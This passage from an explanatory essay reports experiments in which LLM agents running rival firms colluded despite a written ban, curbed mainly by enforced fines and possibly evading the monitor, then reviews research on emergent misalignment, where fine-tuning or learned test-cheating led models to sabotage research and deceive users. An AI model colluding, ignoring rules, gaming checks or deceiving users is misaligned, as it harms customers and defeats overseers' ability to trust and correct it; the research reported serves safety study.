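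In a third of the 270 runs, the agents had no rules about collusion. In another third, their written instructions banned it, but nothing enforced the ban. In the rest, a program checked each round's published quantities for signs of collusion, and a second program issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. The agents also received a notice each round with their current standing and advice on how to return to good standing.

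| Firms run by | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The table gives the average rating for each pair. Severe collusion, the highest rating, occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban and 5.6 per cent with enforcement. The ban made little difference on average. Firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it, but this may be chance, as there were only 15 runs in each cell. More than half of the participants in the traffic light task obeyed a rule that carried no penalty. But the agents had been explicitly told to seek profit, which conflicted with the ban, whereas nobody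 had told the participants to maximise their earnings.

The theory behind the experiment now includes the chance of detection, which the earlier formula left out. This makes it equivalent to Becker's deterrence condition, under which collusion is unprofitable when the expected fine exceeds the gain. Suppose a firm earns 1,000 a round by competing and 1,300 by colluding. A 35 per cent fine takes 455, which is more than the gain of 300, so it is enough if the program detects collusion every time. If the program detects it only half the time, the expected fine is about 228, and collusion is still profitable. A 75 per cent fine would make it unprofitable by raising the expected fine to about 488.

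This is the closest match in any test so far to people whose restraint depends on enforcement. The agents did not settle into honest competition on their own. The institution acted against them in 81 of the 90 runs that included it and issued 427 fines. By contrast, the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment gave more as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had paid a fine.

The result leaves three questions about how the enforcement worked. The notices gave advice as well as threats, so part of the effect may come from agents learning what competition looks like. The program that punished collusion also looked for much the same signs that the researchers used to measure it, so agents may have avoided those signs while colluding in some other way. Profits were 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, which suggests less collusion, but fines account for part of the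 difference. Finally, the researchers never withdrew enforcement in the middle of a run, and nobody has tested whether agents would keep competing after the fines stopped. They might, because they kept written notes from round to round, and generosity briefly outlasted the cooperative game in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment.

### When further training weakens restraint

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a particular task. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that this can weaken a model's restraint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while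 the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The training in this experiment taught the model something worse than the researchers had intended. Unlike when police are withdrawn, nobody removed a sanction, and the model did not start to exploit a new opportunity. The broad change did not appear in a comparison group where the examples contained the same faulty code but the user asked for it to teach a class on security. This suggests that the model responded to what the act implied about the assistant, not to the faulty code. Parents in Haifa may have reacted in a similar way to the day-care fine, which changed what lateness meant.

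Ordinary training can have the same effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to sabotage research and deceive its users in other settings. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, a method researchers call inoculation, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. When Anthropic instead used standard training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some longer tasks.

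Later work found limits to the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several attempts to repeat the finding and concludes that the effect is far less universal than the first results suggested. The effect also appears late in training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested them every few steps. In the seven training runs that produced the effect, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average before it appeared. A developer who stopped training before that point would lose little of the new skill, although in one run the model had learned only 75 per cent of the task.

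*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways for a company to protect a model while customers fine-tune it. Mixing ordinary examples into the customer's data worked best overall, provided the company chose ones that a well-behaved model and a misaligned one predicted very differently. A misaligned model is fairly easy to repair. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two studies that found several quick methods, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough.

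So restraint in a model can disappear and return much faster than restraint in a person brought up under a different set of rules. But the quick repairs may be less complete than they look. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which three methods that developers use in practice all reduced misbehaviour. Some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless requests, so a developer who checked the model with ordinary questions would miss it.
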